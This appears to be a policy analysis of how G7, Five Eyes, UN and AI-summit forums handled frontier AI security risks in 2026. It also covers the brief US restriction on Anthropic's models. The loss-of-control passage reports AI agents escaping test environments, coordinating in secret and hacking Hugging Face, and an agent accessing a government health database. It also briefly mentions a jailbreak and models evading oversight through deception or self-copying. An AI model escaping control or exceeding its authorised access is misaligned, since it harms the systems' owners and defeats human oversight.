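# Small closed ministerial groups and broad forums for frontier AI security risks

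## What kinds of forum are being compared?

On 23 September 2026, executives of the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the United Nations Security Council in public on the dangers of increasingly powerful AI, according to *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (Arab News). On 20 October, the digital and technology ministers of the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies met online to discuss how to share information and respond quickly when a cyber attack involves advanced AI, according to *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* (Jiji Press).

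Governments discuss the national security risks of AI mainly in settings such as closed ministerial groups and broad forums. In a closed ministerial group, ministers from a few invited governments meet and keep their discussion confidential, though they may publish a statement afterwards. A broad forum is a body or summit open to all states, or to a large and politically mixed set of them. The UN Security Council has only fifteen members, but it counts as a broad forum because rival states sit on it together and it acts on behalf of all UN members.

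Closed groups usually consist of "like-minded" governments, which regard one another as partners in security and values. "Like-minded" is a political label with no fixed membership. Some arrangements fall between closed groups and broad forums, such as open coalitions, in which a few governments start alone, publish their text and let others join. The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began under Japan's presidency in 2023, has grown in roughly this way. Its voluntary Friends Group included 69 countries and the European Union by August 2026, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report on the October meeting.

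### The risks, and who knows about them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the set changes with each major release. The statement France published as chair of the October meeting divided frontier AI risks into two groups, 春夏冬 reported. The first covers risks from the models themselves, namely cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could end in a loss of control. The second covers misuse by malicious actors for cyber attacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Governments also worry about the theft of models and about military use.

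Which information is secret, and who holds it, varies by risk. This matters when comparing forums because ministers can be candid only about what they know.

In cyber security, a model that finds software flaws helps both defenders and attackers. The sensitive information is the list of unrepaired flaws and the test results showing how well a particular model finds and exploits them. The company that built the model has those results, and an AI security institute, a government body that tests advanced models, may have its own. Intelligence agencies are responsible for finding out which hostile groups use such tools. At a public meeting of the Security Council, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for what was in effect a closed forum, according to Xinhua's report *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He wanted secure channels through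 which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share new vulnerabilities and threats.

It is hazardous to publish tests of whether a model can help someone make biological or chemical weapons. To judge whether the help is real, testers must know which steps in making a weapon are hard, and a detailed account of where the model succeeded could guide someone trying to make one. Companies and testing institutes hold the results, while defence laboratories and intelligence agencies hold much of the background knowledge. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France made the risk of AI helping with such weapons part of its case for bringing AI to the Security Council. It argued that AI gives more people access to dual-use expertise, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends.

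Loss of control concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves by running programs, opening websites and sending messages. An agent is out of control when it acts outside its operators' instructions and they fail to notice or stop it. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the Council briefing, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The Center on International Cooperation describes both cases. A government in Australia's position can inspect its own servers, but the company holds the record of what the agent was asked to do and how it came to do something else, and intelligence agencies can add little to that.

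The British Foreign Secretary told the UN Security Council that governments must be able to see and assess what AI companies are doing, and that the leading companies had committed to allow this (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He also said that Britain's AI Security Institute worked "hand in glove" with the United States and the leading laboratories. Few governments have such a relationship, so even among partners some ministers come to meetings knowing much more than others.

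A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and the model runs on, gets the model without paying to train it. The company knows how it guards the weights and may know that somebody got in, but often only an intelligence agency can tell who it was. If the agency learned this from a foreign partner, the partner decides who else may see the intelligence, a rule called originator control, so a minister cannot simply repeat it to colleagues at a meeting. Theft is only one way to attack a model. A cybersecurity policy text on the Italian news site Cybersecitalia (2026) lists the poisoning of models and the compromise of their software supply chains alongside the theft of sensitive data.

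Military use reverses the pattern, because states hold most of the secrets. Defence ministries, intelligence agencies and their contractors know how armed forces choose targets with AI and what they plan next. An ninh Thủ đô reported in *Tổng Thư ký Liên hợp quốc* that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told a Security Council debate that current wars had become a testing ground for AI targeting. He also said that joining AI to nuclear command and control was a recipe for disaster. Ministers could discuss military use openly without any company's help, but they probably have less reason to do so than with anything else on the list.

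The UN holds very little of this information. The Journal reports in *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’* that Guterres asked the countries at the forefront of the technology to share what they learn about emerging safety risks.

### Four features that vary independently

Forums can differ in the number of members, their political alignment, the secrecy of the discussion and the legal force of the result. Any of these can change while the others stay the same, but people who argue over these forums tend to treat "small", "like-minded", "secret" and "weak" as if they always went together.

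Talks between the United States and China involve only two governments and are held behind closed doors, but the two governments are not like-minded. In September 2026 they discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* in The Straits Times. An agreed line for such alerts is called an incident channel, and it exists because the parties do not trust each other.

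A UN body can work in private. The Security Council's provisional rules make public meetings the default, but the Council may decide to meet in private and then issue only a brief communiqué. Its members also confer in closed consultations that leave no official record, and they can gather informally outside the official programme in Arria-formula meetings. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists formal Council meetings on AI in July 2023 and December 2024, as well as Arria-formula meetings on the subject.

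Membership can change during a meeting. On 20 October the G7 limited its discussion of AI security to its own members and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. For the other item, the protection of young people online, it let in Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea, as 春夏冬 noted. The hosts evidently thought that security needed the smaller group.

Whether governments are aligned is harder to establish than which ones attend, since governments that trust each other with intelligence may disagree about AI. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that on 22 September Canada, Germany and 18 other countries, including South Africa and Turkey, called on UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification (checks by others that a party is doing what it promised). It also reports that President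 Donald Trump told the General Assembly the same day that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Canada and Germany belong to the G7 with the United States, but that week their position on an international regulator was closer to South Africa's.

A forum's size and secrecy do not determine whether its decisions are legally binding. The fifteen members of the Security Council can bind all 193 UN members, while the General Assembly, which includes all 193, can only make recommendations on security matters like these. Agreements among G7 ministers are not legally binding, even on the G7 members.

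| Forum | Members | Political alignment | Secrecy of the discussion | Legal force of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Country Ministerial | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States | Like-minded; close intelligence partners | Closed; communiqué afterwards | None |
| G7 | Seven countries and the EU | Like-minded, but divided over AI regulation | Closed; declaration or chair's statement afterwards | None |
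| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Mixed; includes the United States, China and Russia | Mostly closed; declaration if members agree | None |
| AI summits | Each host chooses; 28 countries and the EU joined the first declaration, in 2023 | Mixed | Public sessions beside closed ones | None |
| UN Security Council | 15, five of them permanent | Mixed; rivals hold vetoes | Public by default; can meet in private | Can bind all UN members |
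| UN General Assembly's AI bodies | A scientific panel of 40 experts; a Global Dialogue open to all 193 states | Mixed | Dialogue largely public; panel drafts in private and publishes | None; they inform and advise |
| US–China talks | Two | Rivals | Closed; each side gives its own account | Political commitments |

The table does not show which ministers attend each forum. The Five Country Ministerial gathers interior and security ministers, who typically oversee police or domestic intelligence. The G7 digital meetings gather digital ministers, who more often oversee regulators and, in some countries, the testing institute. The two closed groups can therefore have quite different confidential information to share, even though their memberships overlap.

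The Assembly created its scientific panel in 2025, and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance had meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, according to Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority*. The panel assesses evidence and governments discuss it in the Dialogue, so neither body has the job of setting rules.

### How ministers produce a text

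Officials do most of the work on a ministerial text before the ministers arrive. They circulate a draft, often weeks ahead, and argue over it line by line, putting square brackets around the phrases still in dispute. Ministers then spend their session on whatever officials could not settle and on anything they want to tell one another in confidence. Afterwards the chair publishes the agreed public statement, or communiqué, which normally has no legal force. Working groups of officials continue to work until the next meeting.

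The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026 and issued a joint declaration, which opens "We, the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers" (G7, 2026). They agreed to discuss further a mutual understanding of frameworks for assessing AI risk, according to *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*, published by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. In June, the G7 leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026). By October, the digital ministers had gone further and agreed to consider common methods for assessing AI risks, according to Jiji Press.

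The October document was a chair's statement, which is weaker than a declaration because the chair issues it in its own name and the other members need not stand behind each sentence. Readers looking for commitments therefore have to check whether each statement is attributed to the chair or to the members. For example, France presented the recognition that the risks and opportunities of frontier AI are global by nature as its presidency's own, not the members' collective view. As 春夏冬 pointed out, France recorded only that members had been able to consider a proposed high-level group to coordinate the G7's work.

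Below ministerial level, the G7 already had four standing groups whose work touches on AI security: a digital and technology working group, a group of national cybersecurity agencies, a group of cyber experts from financial authorities, and the Ise-Shima Cyber Group on the foreign-policy side. Such groups tend to publish mild statements. In October 2025, for example, the cyber experts from financial authorities encouraged governments to monitor AI developments and address new cyber risks, according to HM Treasury (2025).

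### Consensus and the veto

The G7 has no charter and no voting procedure. Like most of the forums in the table, it works by consensus, which means participants adopt a text only if none of them objects. This requires less of a government than a yes vote, because the government can let a text pass by staying silent. A Security Council president used the same procedure in September 2025 to admit extra speakers, saying "There being no objection, it is so decided", according to the United Nations transcript.

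The rule lets every member block a text, and drafters have developed ways to handle objections. They can make the disputed sentence vaguer, or they can move it into a chair's statement, as France may have done with the remark about global risks. The governments that agree can also publish a statement without those that object, as 20 countries did at the 193-member General Assembly.

A substantive resolution in the Security Council needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. An abstention does not block a resolution, and the veto does not apply to procedural decisions, such as whether to put a subject on the agenda. So no permanent member could have vetoed the briefing of 23 September, but any of them could veto a resolution that followed from it. The Stimson Center, a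 Washington research institute, observed of the Council's AI debate that the permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. The permanent members also happen to include the two dominant AI powers, the United States and China.

A small group escapes only part of this problem. Under consensus, any G7 member, including Italy, can block a text, just as the United States can block a Council resolution. But China and Russia are not in the G7, so they cannot object there. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that Russia told the Council that states should decide on controls nationally and that any dialogue must be intergovernmental, inclusive and based on consensus. Russia has a veto only in the Security Council, but a consensus rule would give it the same power to block decisions in any new body it joined.

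The first argument for closed ministerial groups is candour. Ministers who trust one another and expect no leaks should admit more about incidents and weaknesses than they would in public. Whether they do is uncertain, because much of the relevant knowledge is held by companies or is under originator control. Enforcement is a problem for both kinds of forum, since a communiqué binds nobody and any of five members can veto a decision by the UN Security Council, the one body that can bind every state. Enforcement also requires a way to check compliance. How to evaluate and verify models as fast as the technology develops was one of four questions before the Council in September, according to ABC Color's *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA* (2026). A closed group that excludes China may agree sooner, but it cannot obtain a promise from China. The many governments outside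 both the G7 and the Five Country Ministerial face the same AI agents and software flaws but have no say in what the ministers decide.

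## How have small groups of ministers used closed meetings on frontier AI?

Between May and October 2026, small groups of ministers or leaders held at least six closed meetings with frontier AI on the agenda. The G7's digital ministers met in May and October, its leaders in June and its finance ministers in mid-October. The interior and security ministers of the Five Country Ministerial met in August, and Canada convened a group of ministers in September whose membership is still unclear. Outside these meetings, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the same five countries, issued a public warning in June, and Britain and Canada announced a partnership on AI security in October.

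The May meeting in Paris produced little on security. The digital ministers agreed to keep discussing how their countries assess AI risk. Two weeks later, the United States cut off foreign access to two of the most capable models available, which gave its partners a more urgent issue to raise.

### The American order of 12 June

On Friday 12 June, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, presumably because it had no quick way to tell which of them were American. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)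 reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter containing the order. Commerce administers American export controls, which can apply inside the United States because they treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's country.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and repair its flaws, which were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models. Anthropic had an interest in making the discovery look trivial. It also said the government had presented its evidence only verbally, which makes the dispute hard for outsiders to judge.

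Other governments cared most about Mythos, which Anthropic had designed to find flaws in computer code. *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (The Nightly, 2026) reports that before the order, selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, communications, power and water, could scan their own systems with it. The European Union was still asking for access so it could study the model. The Indian Express reported that many officials in Europe and Britain took the order as a reminder of how much they depend on American suppliers.

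### Evian and the "trusted partners" scheme

The G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, with Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea as partner countries. On the sidelines of the opening dinner, representatives of several countries discussed access to advanced American models with American officials, mainly the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Under the scheme they discussed, "trusted partners" would use the models to build better cyber defences against rivals such as China. These partners could be countries or companies, according to Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*, which carried a Reuters report based on unnamed diplomats. A White House official replied only that the administration was in open communication with its allies and was still dealing with the security concerns about Anthropic's model.

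On the last day, the leaders held a closed working lunch with about a dozen technology executives. Public information about it comes largely from press reports and attendees. According to The Indian Express, citing CNBC, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both proposed that the United States lead international cooperation on AI risks. Amodei wanted this cooperation to include structured access to frontier models and a chip trade that excluded China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, said other leaders accepted this too.

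Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said at the lunch that both sides would gain if the EU used the best AI models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. She also praised American efforts to make AI firms release powerful models responsibly. Her remarks came five days after the order and suggest that she was trying to win access by persuasion and saw little to gain from complaining publicly.

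The published results covered much less than the agenda. Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, listed nine statements that the leaders had adopted unanimously, on subjects including cancer, Ebola and drug trafficking. None of their titles mentions AI. The only paragraph on frontier AI is in the G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). In it, the leaders ask their finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks with supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. They also ask the G7's cyber expert group to share more information "as appropriate" and to identify good practice, and encourage cybersecurity agencies to talk more with existing G7 groups.

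That paragraph sets no deadline, creates no new body, and does not mention the American order or the trusted partners scheme. Elsewhere the statement calls on all countries to avoid arbitrary export restrictions, but that passage is about energy and other commodities.

Bitter (2026), a member of the G7 Research Group in Toronto, reports a stronger promise in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*. Bitter quotes the leaders as agreeing unanimously to share data and to support impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing "artificial intelligence models and algorithmic systems". The growth statement does not contain these words. They probably come from the leaders' call for a safer digital space for minors, the only one of the nine statements with a digital title. If so, the promise concerns children and online platforms, not national security.

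Macron also announced an agreement that goes well beyond the paragraph on frontier AI. He told reporters that a number of democracies would build a platform over the coming months to cooperate on AI risks. The platform would set common standards and let members share what they learned about effects on cyber security and security more broadly. He wanted to keep frontier models out of the hands of authoritarian regimes, and he argued that democracies could not do this by failing to cooperate with each other. Ministers were to finalise the work in September.

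This commitment is known from the host's account of a closed discussion, so outsiders cannot tell which governments agreed to it or how firmly. The French chair's statement in October gives some reason for doubt, because it recorded only that the G7's digital ministers had been able to consider a high-level group to coordinate their work. If that group was what remained of Macron's platform, the announced agreement had become only an option after four months of negotiation.

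The trusted partners scheme did even less well, and there is no public sign that the governments ever set it up. The United States revoked its order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's (2026) timeline, which removed the immediate reason for the scheme. Lutnick wrote on X that exporting either model no longer required a licence, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide.

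Pressure from allies may have helped to end the restriction, but the public evidence does not separate it from other possible causes. Allies lobbied Lutnick at Evian, and he announced the withdrawal two weeks later. Macron had predicted progress within weeks and argued that nobody would pay for American models that might be shut off at any moment. Lutnick gave other reasons. He cited his department's new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the danger that a product ends up with the wrong users. He also said that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The government probably faced pressure at home too, because the shutdown had also cut off Anthropic's American customers.

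The allies regained access but had no say over it, and Commerce could still withdraw it whenever it saw fit, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Anthropic continued Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos, which it had said would add 150 more organisations. The EU still had no access to Mythos. A Commission spokesman looked forward to more intensive talks with Anthropic and said the EU could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to the same article.

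Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that he wanted trusted partners to take part in the process, so that governments would apply similar controls together instead of having them imposed. The scheme discussed at Evian, as far as the diplomats described it, would have given partners access to the models, which is less than Sharaf wanted.

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that it undercuts global safety and governance. The volatility is hard to dispute after an order that lasted 18 days. It is a practical problem for a closed group, because ministers cannot plan joint cyber defence around a model that one member may suddenly withdraw.

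### The Five Eyes warning of 22 June

Five days after Evian, while the American order was still in force, the Five Eyes published a warning about frontier AI and cyber attacks. Reports disagree about who issued it. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* attributes it to the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council, a forum of the bodies that review the intelligence agencies' conduct.

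Six officials signed the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), which the Australian government published on its cyber security website. Four head the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The other two were the acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the head of cyber security at the National Security Agency. No minister signed it, and neither did the oversight council.

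The agencies expected frontier models to exceed what industry anticipated and to transform both attack and defence. They said, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Their main reason was that AI shortens the time between discovering a software flaw and exploiting it, so an organisation that takes weeks to install a patch is exposed for longer than before.

They addressed the warning to boards and executives, and asked them to do five things:

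- connect fewer systems to outside networks;
- install security updates faster;
- deal with old systems that no longer receive support;
- limit who can reach critical systems;
- rehearse for breaches.

The agencies admitted that these actions "are not new". What had changed, in their view, was the urgency.

The warning contains no test results and names no model or incident. The agencies may have based their forecast of "months" on secret intelligence, tests of unreleased models, or what AI companies had already published. Readers cannot check the forecast or tell from the document how much more the five governments know than everyone else.

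New Zealand's NCSC's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) describes some of what followed in that country. The agency was accessing frontier models and working with their providers, and it planned more guidance for businesses and government. It did not name the models, but they were presumably not Fable 5 or Mythos 5, since the American order still barred foreign nationals from using those. New Zealand could have carried out these national plans without a joint statement, although a warning with six signatures from five countries probably got more attention from company boards than one from New Zealand alone.

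### The Five Country Ministerial in Sydney

The five countries' interior and security ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. They were Tony Burke of Australia, Gary Anandasangaree of Canada, Mark Mitchell of New Zealand, Shabana Mahmood of the United Kingdom and Markwayne Mullin of the United States. Burke told reporters that the "massive acceleration in the capacity to cause harm" through AI had dominated the talks, according to Daily Sabah's *'Five Eyes' intel alliance weighs using AI to combat terrorism*.

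The group's 2024 communiqué already had a section on AI's national security risks (Five Country Ministerial, 2024). By August 2026, the ministers had new cases to discuss. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face the month before, and the American restriction had ended only eight weeks earlier.

The communiqué of the Five Country Ministerial (2026) mentions neither event and names no AI company or model. Burke said AI had dominated the talks, but the communiqué's section on AI and national security is only three paragraphs long. Those paragraphs mix promises with descriptions of what the ministers discussed.

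The ministers make only three undertakings in the section. They commit to shaping the opportunities of AI while countering risks to national security from malicious actors. They have committed to work more closely with industry on national security and public safety, including by "enabling timely access to frontier models" to make innovation safer and cyber defences stronger. They also say they will work together to ensure the safe, secure and responsible application of AI.

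According to the communiqué, the ministers discussed what AI models mean for national security and the "characteristics of an artificial intelligence model that may require additional government scrutiny". They also shared lessons from tabletop exercises on AI, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis and decide what they would do. Each country had run its own exercises, and the communiqué records no joint exercise.

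The phrase about timely access is the most concrete of the promises, but it leaves unclear who would get access and how early. Access could go to government testers before a model's release, or to operators of power grids and hospitals afterwards. After the events of June, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had good reason to want the United States to sign such a sentence. But the sentence describes cooperation with industry and does not commit the United States to refrain from another restriction.

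The discussion of model characteristics may have mattered more in the long run. Governments could begin a common rule by agreeing on which models deserve extra scrutiny, based on characteristics such as skill at finding software flaws or the ability to act for long periods without supervision. The communiqué does not list the characteristics the ministers considered or record whether they agreed on any. It also omits what the national exercises tested and what went wrong in them, which other governments would probably find most useful.

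The communiqué describes AI as a danger when malicious actors use it, which fits the work of ministers responsible for police, borders and counterterrorism. It does not explicitly mention models that act outside their operators' control, a risk the G7's digital ministers discussed in October. The omission may reflect which ministers attended.

### Canada's meeting of 18 September

Less is known about the meeting that Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, convened on 18 September. The UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says he brought together "like-minded ministers" to strengthen international cooperation on AI safety. The Canadian Press called them G20 ministers, but neither description names the ministers.

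The difference matters because the G20 includes China and Russia. A meeting of ministers from the whole G20 would have been a broad forum, and "like-minded" would be a strange description of it. Both accounts can be right if Solomon invited only some G20 members, such as the G7 countries, Australia and South Korea. That seems more likely, but without an attendance list this is a guess.

The purpose of the meeting is just as uncertain. Macron said in June that ministers would finalise the platform of democracies in September, the month of Solomon's meeting, but the Cabinet Office does not connect the two. It also reports no decision from the meeting on 18 September. It mentions the meeting in the same sentence as the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Carney signed at the UN three days later, but it does not say whether the meeting helped to prepare that text. The public does not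 know which ministers attended or whether they made any promises, so it cannot hold them to any.

### Access to models for testing, and the UK–Canada partnership

A month after Sydney, the United States again restricted a close partner's access when the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration wanted to ensure that the models were secure before companies shared them with partners. Bloomberg had also reported that Anthropic did not share the latest version of Mythos with the institute and gave no explanation.

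Britain was an unlikely target because its institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, according to Anthropic, and its home secretary had signed the Sydney communiqué alongside her American counterpart. The promise of "timely access" set no time limit, and a review might take only days, so the request did not clearly break the promise and Britain could hardly appeal to it.

The administration then allowed American developers to give the institute early access again, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in the Reuters article *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The White House had not yet answered Reuters's request for comment. It is not known whether Britain won the reversal through private talks. British officials had played the matter down in public and insisted that the two governments were working closely together,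 but they would probably have said this whether or not such talks took place.

Two days later Britain and Canada renewed their own partnership on AI security. According to the Cabinet Office, it builds on a May 2024 agreement between their AI security institutes and covers three areas. The governments will work on compatible security standards. They will share more information, with "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". Their technical staff will regularly compare what they know about new models, emerging risks and testing methods, but the governments agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

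The reference to Five Eyes channels is the most distinctive part. A report that a hostile state is using a particular model to attack power stations may reveal how an intelligence agency learned of it, so an AI institute cannot send it to a foreign colleague by ordinary means, as it could a paper on testing methods. The Five Eyes countries already have secure systems and agreed rules for handling such secrets. Britain and Canada can use them for AI without first negotiating new ones, which might take years.

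Originator control still applies to these channels, so Britain and Canada could not pass intelligence supplied by the United States to France or Japan without American consent. The channels also carry only what governments and their agencies hold, and do not oblige an AI company to hand over a model or its test results. Canada and Britain can share what they know about American models more efficiently, but both depend on American companies, and on the US government's tolerance, for much of that knowledge.

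### The G7's ministers in October

The leaders' request at Evian put AI on the finance ministers' agenda, and by 15 October, when the G7's finance ministers met in Bangkok, they were planning tabletop exercises on AI. Exercises suit finance because, if attackers used AI to disable a large bank, supervisors in several countries might have to decide within hours whether to keep payment systems open. They can use an exercise to find out beforehand whether they have each other's telephone numbers and whether the law lets them share a bank's confidential data. The exercises were still only planned at that point, and even a successful one would test only the scenario its designers chose.

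Five days later the digital ministers held their online meeting. Since May they have moved from a mutual understanding of risk assessment towards common methods. This is a real change, because governments can understand each other's tests and still use different ones. But the ministers agreed only to consider common methods, and no member has to adopt one.

### Warnings are common and rules are rare

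The results are unevenly spread across the different kinds. The table includes the Five Eyes warning and the UK–Canada partnership, although neither came from a ministerial meeting.

| Kind of result | Examples from May to October 2026 | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Five Eyes agencies in June; references to AI-enabled terrorism, fraud and state threats in the Sydney communiqué; the chair's account of risks in October | Common |
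| Information sharing | Request to the G7's cyber expert group in June; lessons exchanged in Sydney; G7 talks in October; UK–Canada partnership | Common as a promise, hard to confirm in practice |
| Joint exercises | Planned by G7 finance ministers; the Five Countries compared national exercises | Rare |
| Access to models | Sydney promise of "timely access"; trusted partners scheme, apparently never set up | Often discussed, rarely secured |
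| Rules | None binding; talks on assessment methods, standards and criteria for scrutiny | Absent |

Warnings are common because they are easy to issue. The Five Eyes agencies could publish theirs without revealing secrets, changing laws or getting companies to agree to anything. Information sharing is harder to judge, because if a report sent through a Five Eyes channel stopped an attack, neither the sending nor the receiving government would be likely to announce it. The published texts therefore probably understate what the closed groups achieve by sharing information, though nobody outside can say by how much.

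Partners wanted access to models most urgently, but the meetings have produced the fewest visible results on it. The United States restricted access in June and again in September, then lifted both restrictions itself. Private lobbying may have sped up either reversal. But partners got no published guarantee against a third restriction, and the Commerce Department kept its power to impose one.

The groups wrote no binding rules for frontier models and got only as far as preparatory work. Participants in Sydney discussed which models need extra scrutiny, the G7 showed interest in common assessment methods, and Britain and Canada planned compatible standards. This work could lead to rules, since governments need to measure a model in the same way before they can apply the same limit to it.

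## What have summits and the United Nations done about the same risks?

Britain held the first in the series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It used both formats there on consecutive days, which makes the summit the closest available thing to a direct comparison of the two. On 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a public declaration. On 2 November, a smaller group of governments met AI companies to discuss how to test new models.

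### Bletchley's two sessions

The governments that signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. China and the United States both signed (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, Reuters). The governments were especially worried about cyber security and biotechnology, and recognised that developers might fail to keep a model in line with human intentions. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop their own policies in response, but none committed to testing, delaying or withholding a model.

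The second session had far fewer participants. The chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), lists the EU and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI also took part. The list does not include China or any Chinese company.

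Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, described the participants as "like-minded governments" in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). But 18 of the 28 countries were missing from the second list, including Spain and the Netherlands, which are not rivals of Britain and were linked to the session through the EU. Political alignment therefore explains only part of the selection. Britain also seems to have wanted governments that had their own AI companies or the money and staff to test models. Whether China should attend the summit at all had been disputed beforehand.

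The governments in the smaller group accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release, with particular attention to national security. They planned to work towards shared testing methods, to lend one another staff and, when it was safe, to share results with other countries where a company would release the model. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, as its contribution.

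This began the testing relationship that the Trump administration interrupted and then restored in 2026. In the statement, which came from the chair, the governments only "plan" to do most of these things, "depending on their circumstances" or "as appropriate". It did not oblige the US government to let a British institute see an American model early.

The small session may have achieved more because China was absent, but the two sessions also had different subjects, and the companies that owned the models took part in the small one. A government that wants to test a model needs the developer's consent or a law that compels the developer to allow it, so Britain could probably have arranged tests with American companies even with China present.

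The summit's broad membership was useful for gathering experts to assess the science. According to Sunak, every country present committed to nominate experts for a report on the state of AI science, an idea he borrowed from the UN's climate panel. *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (UK government, 2023), a statement by the summit's chair, says that Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead the work. Bengio's team published its first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. Governments do not have to act on the reports, but it is now harder for them to dispute what the evidence is.

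### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the hosts again convened a smaller and a larger group. The same ten countries and the EU that had attended Bletchley's second session issued the leaders' declaration. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign.

The ministers' statement remains the most specific text on security risks that the summits have produced. The signatories described capabilities that would make a model severely dangerous, such as giving real help to a non-state group trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or evading human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They wanted to work out common thresholds, meaning levels of risk that would be unacceptable without safeguards, and to have proposals ready for the next summit. Sixteen companies,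 including China's Zhipu AI, separately promised to set their own thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

The next summit's statement did not include the governments' thresholds. France and India chaired that meeting in Paris in February 2025 and gave it a wider agenda of jobs, energy use, public-interest projects and access to AI for poorer countries. About 60 countries, including China, signed the statement, which was on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. It contained only general language on safety and referred to the voluntary commitments of the earlier summits.

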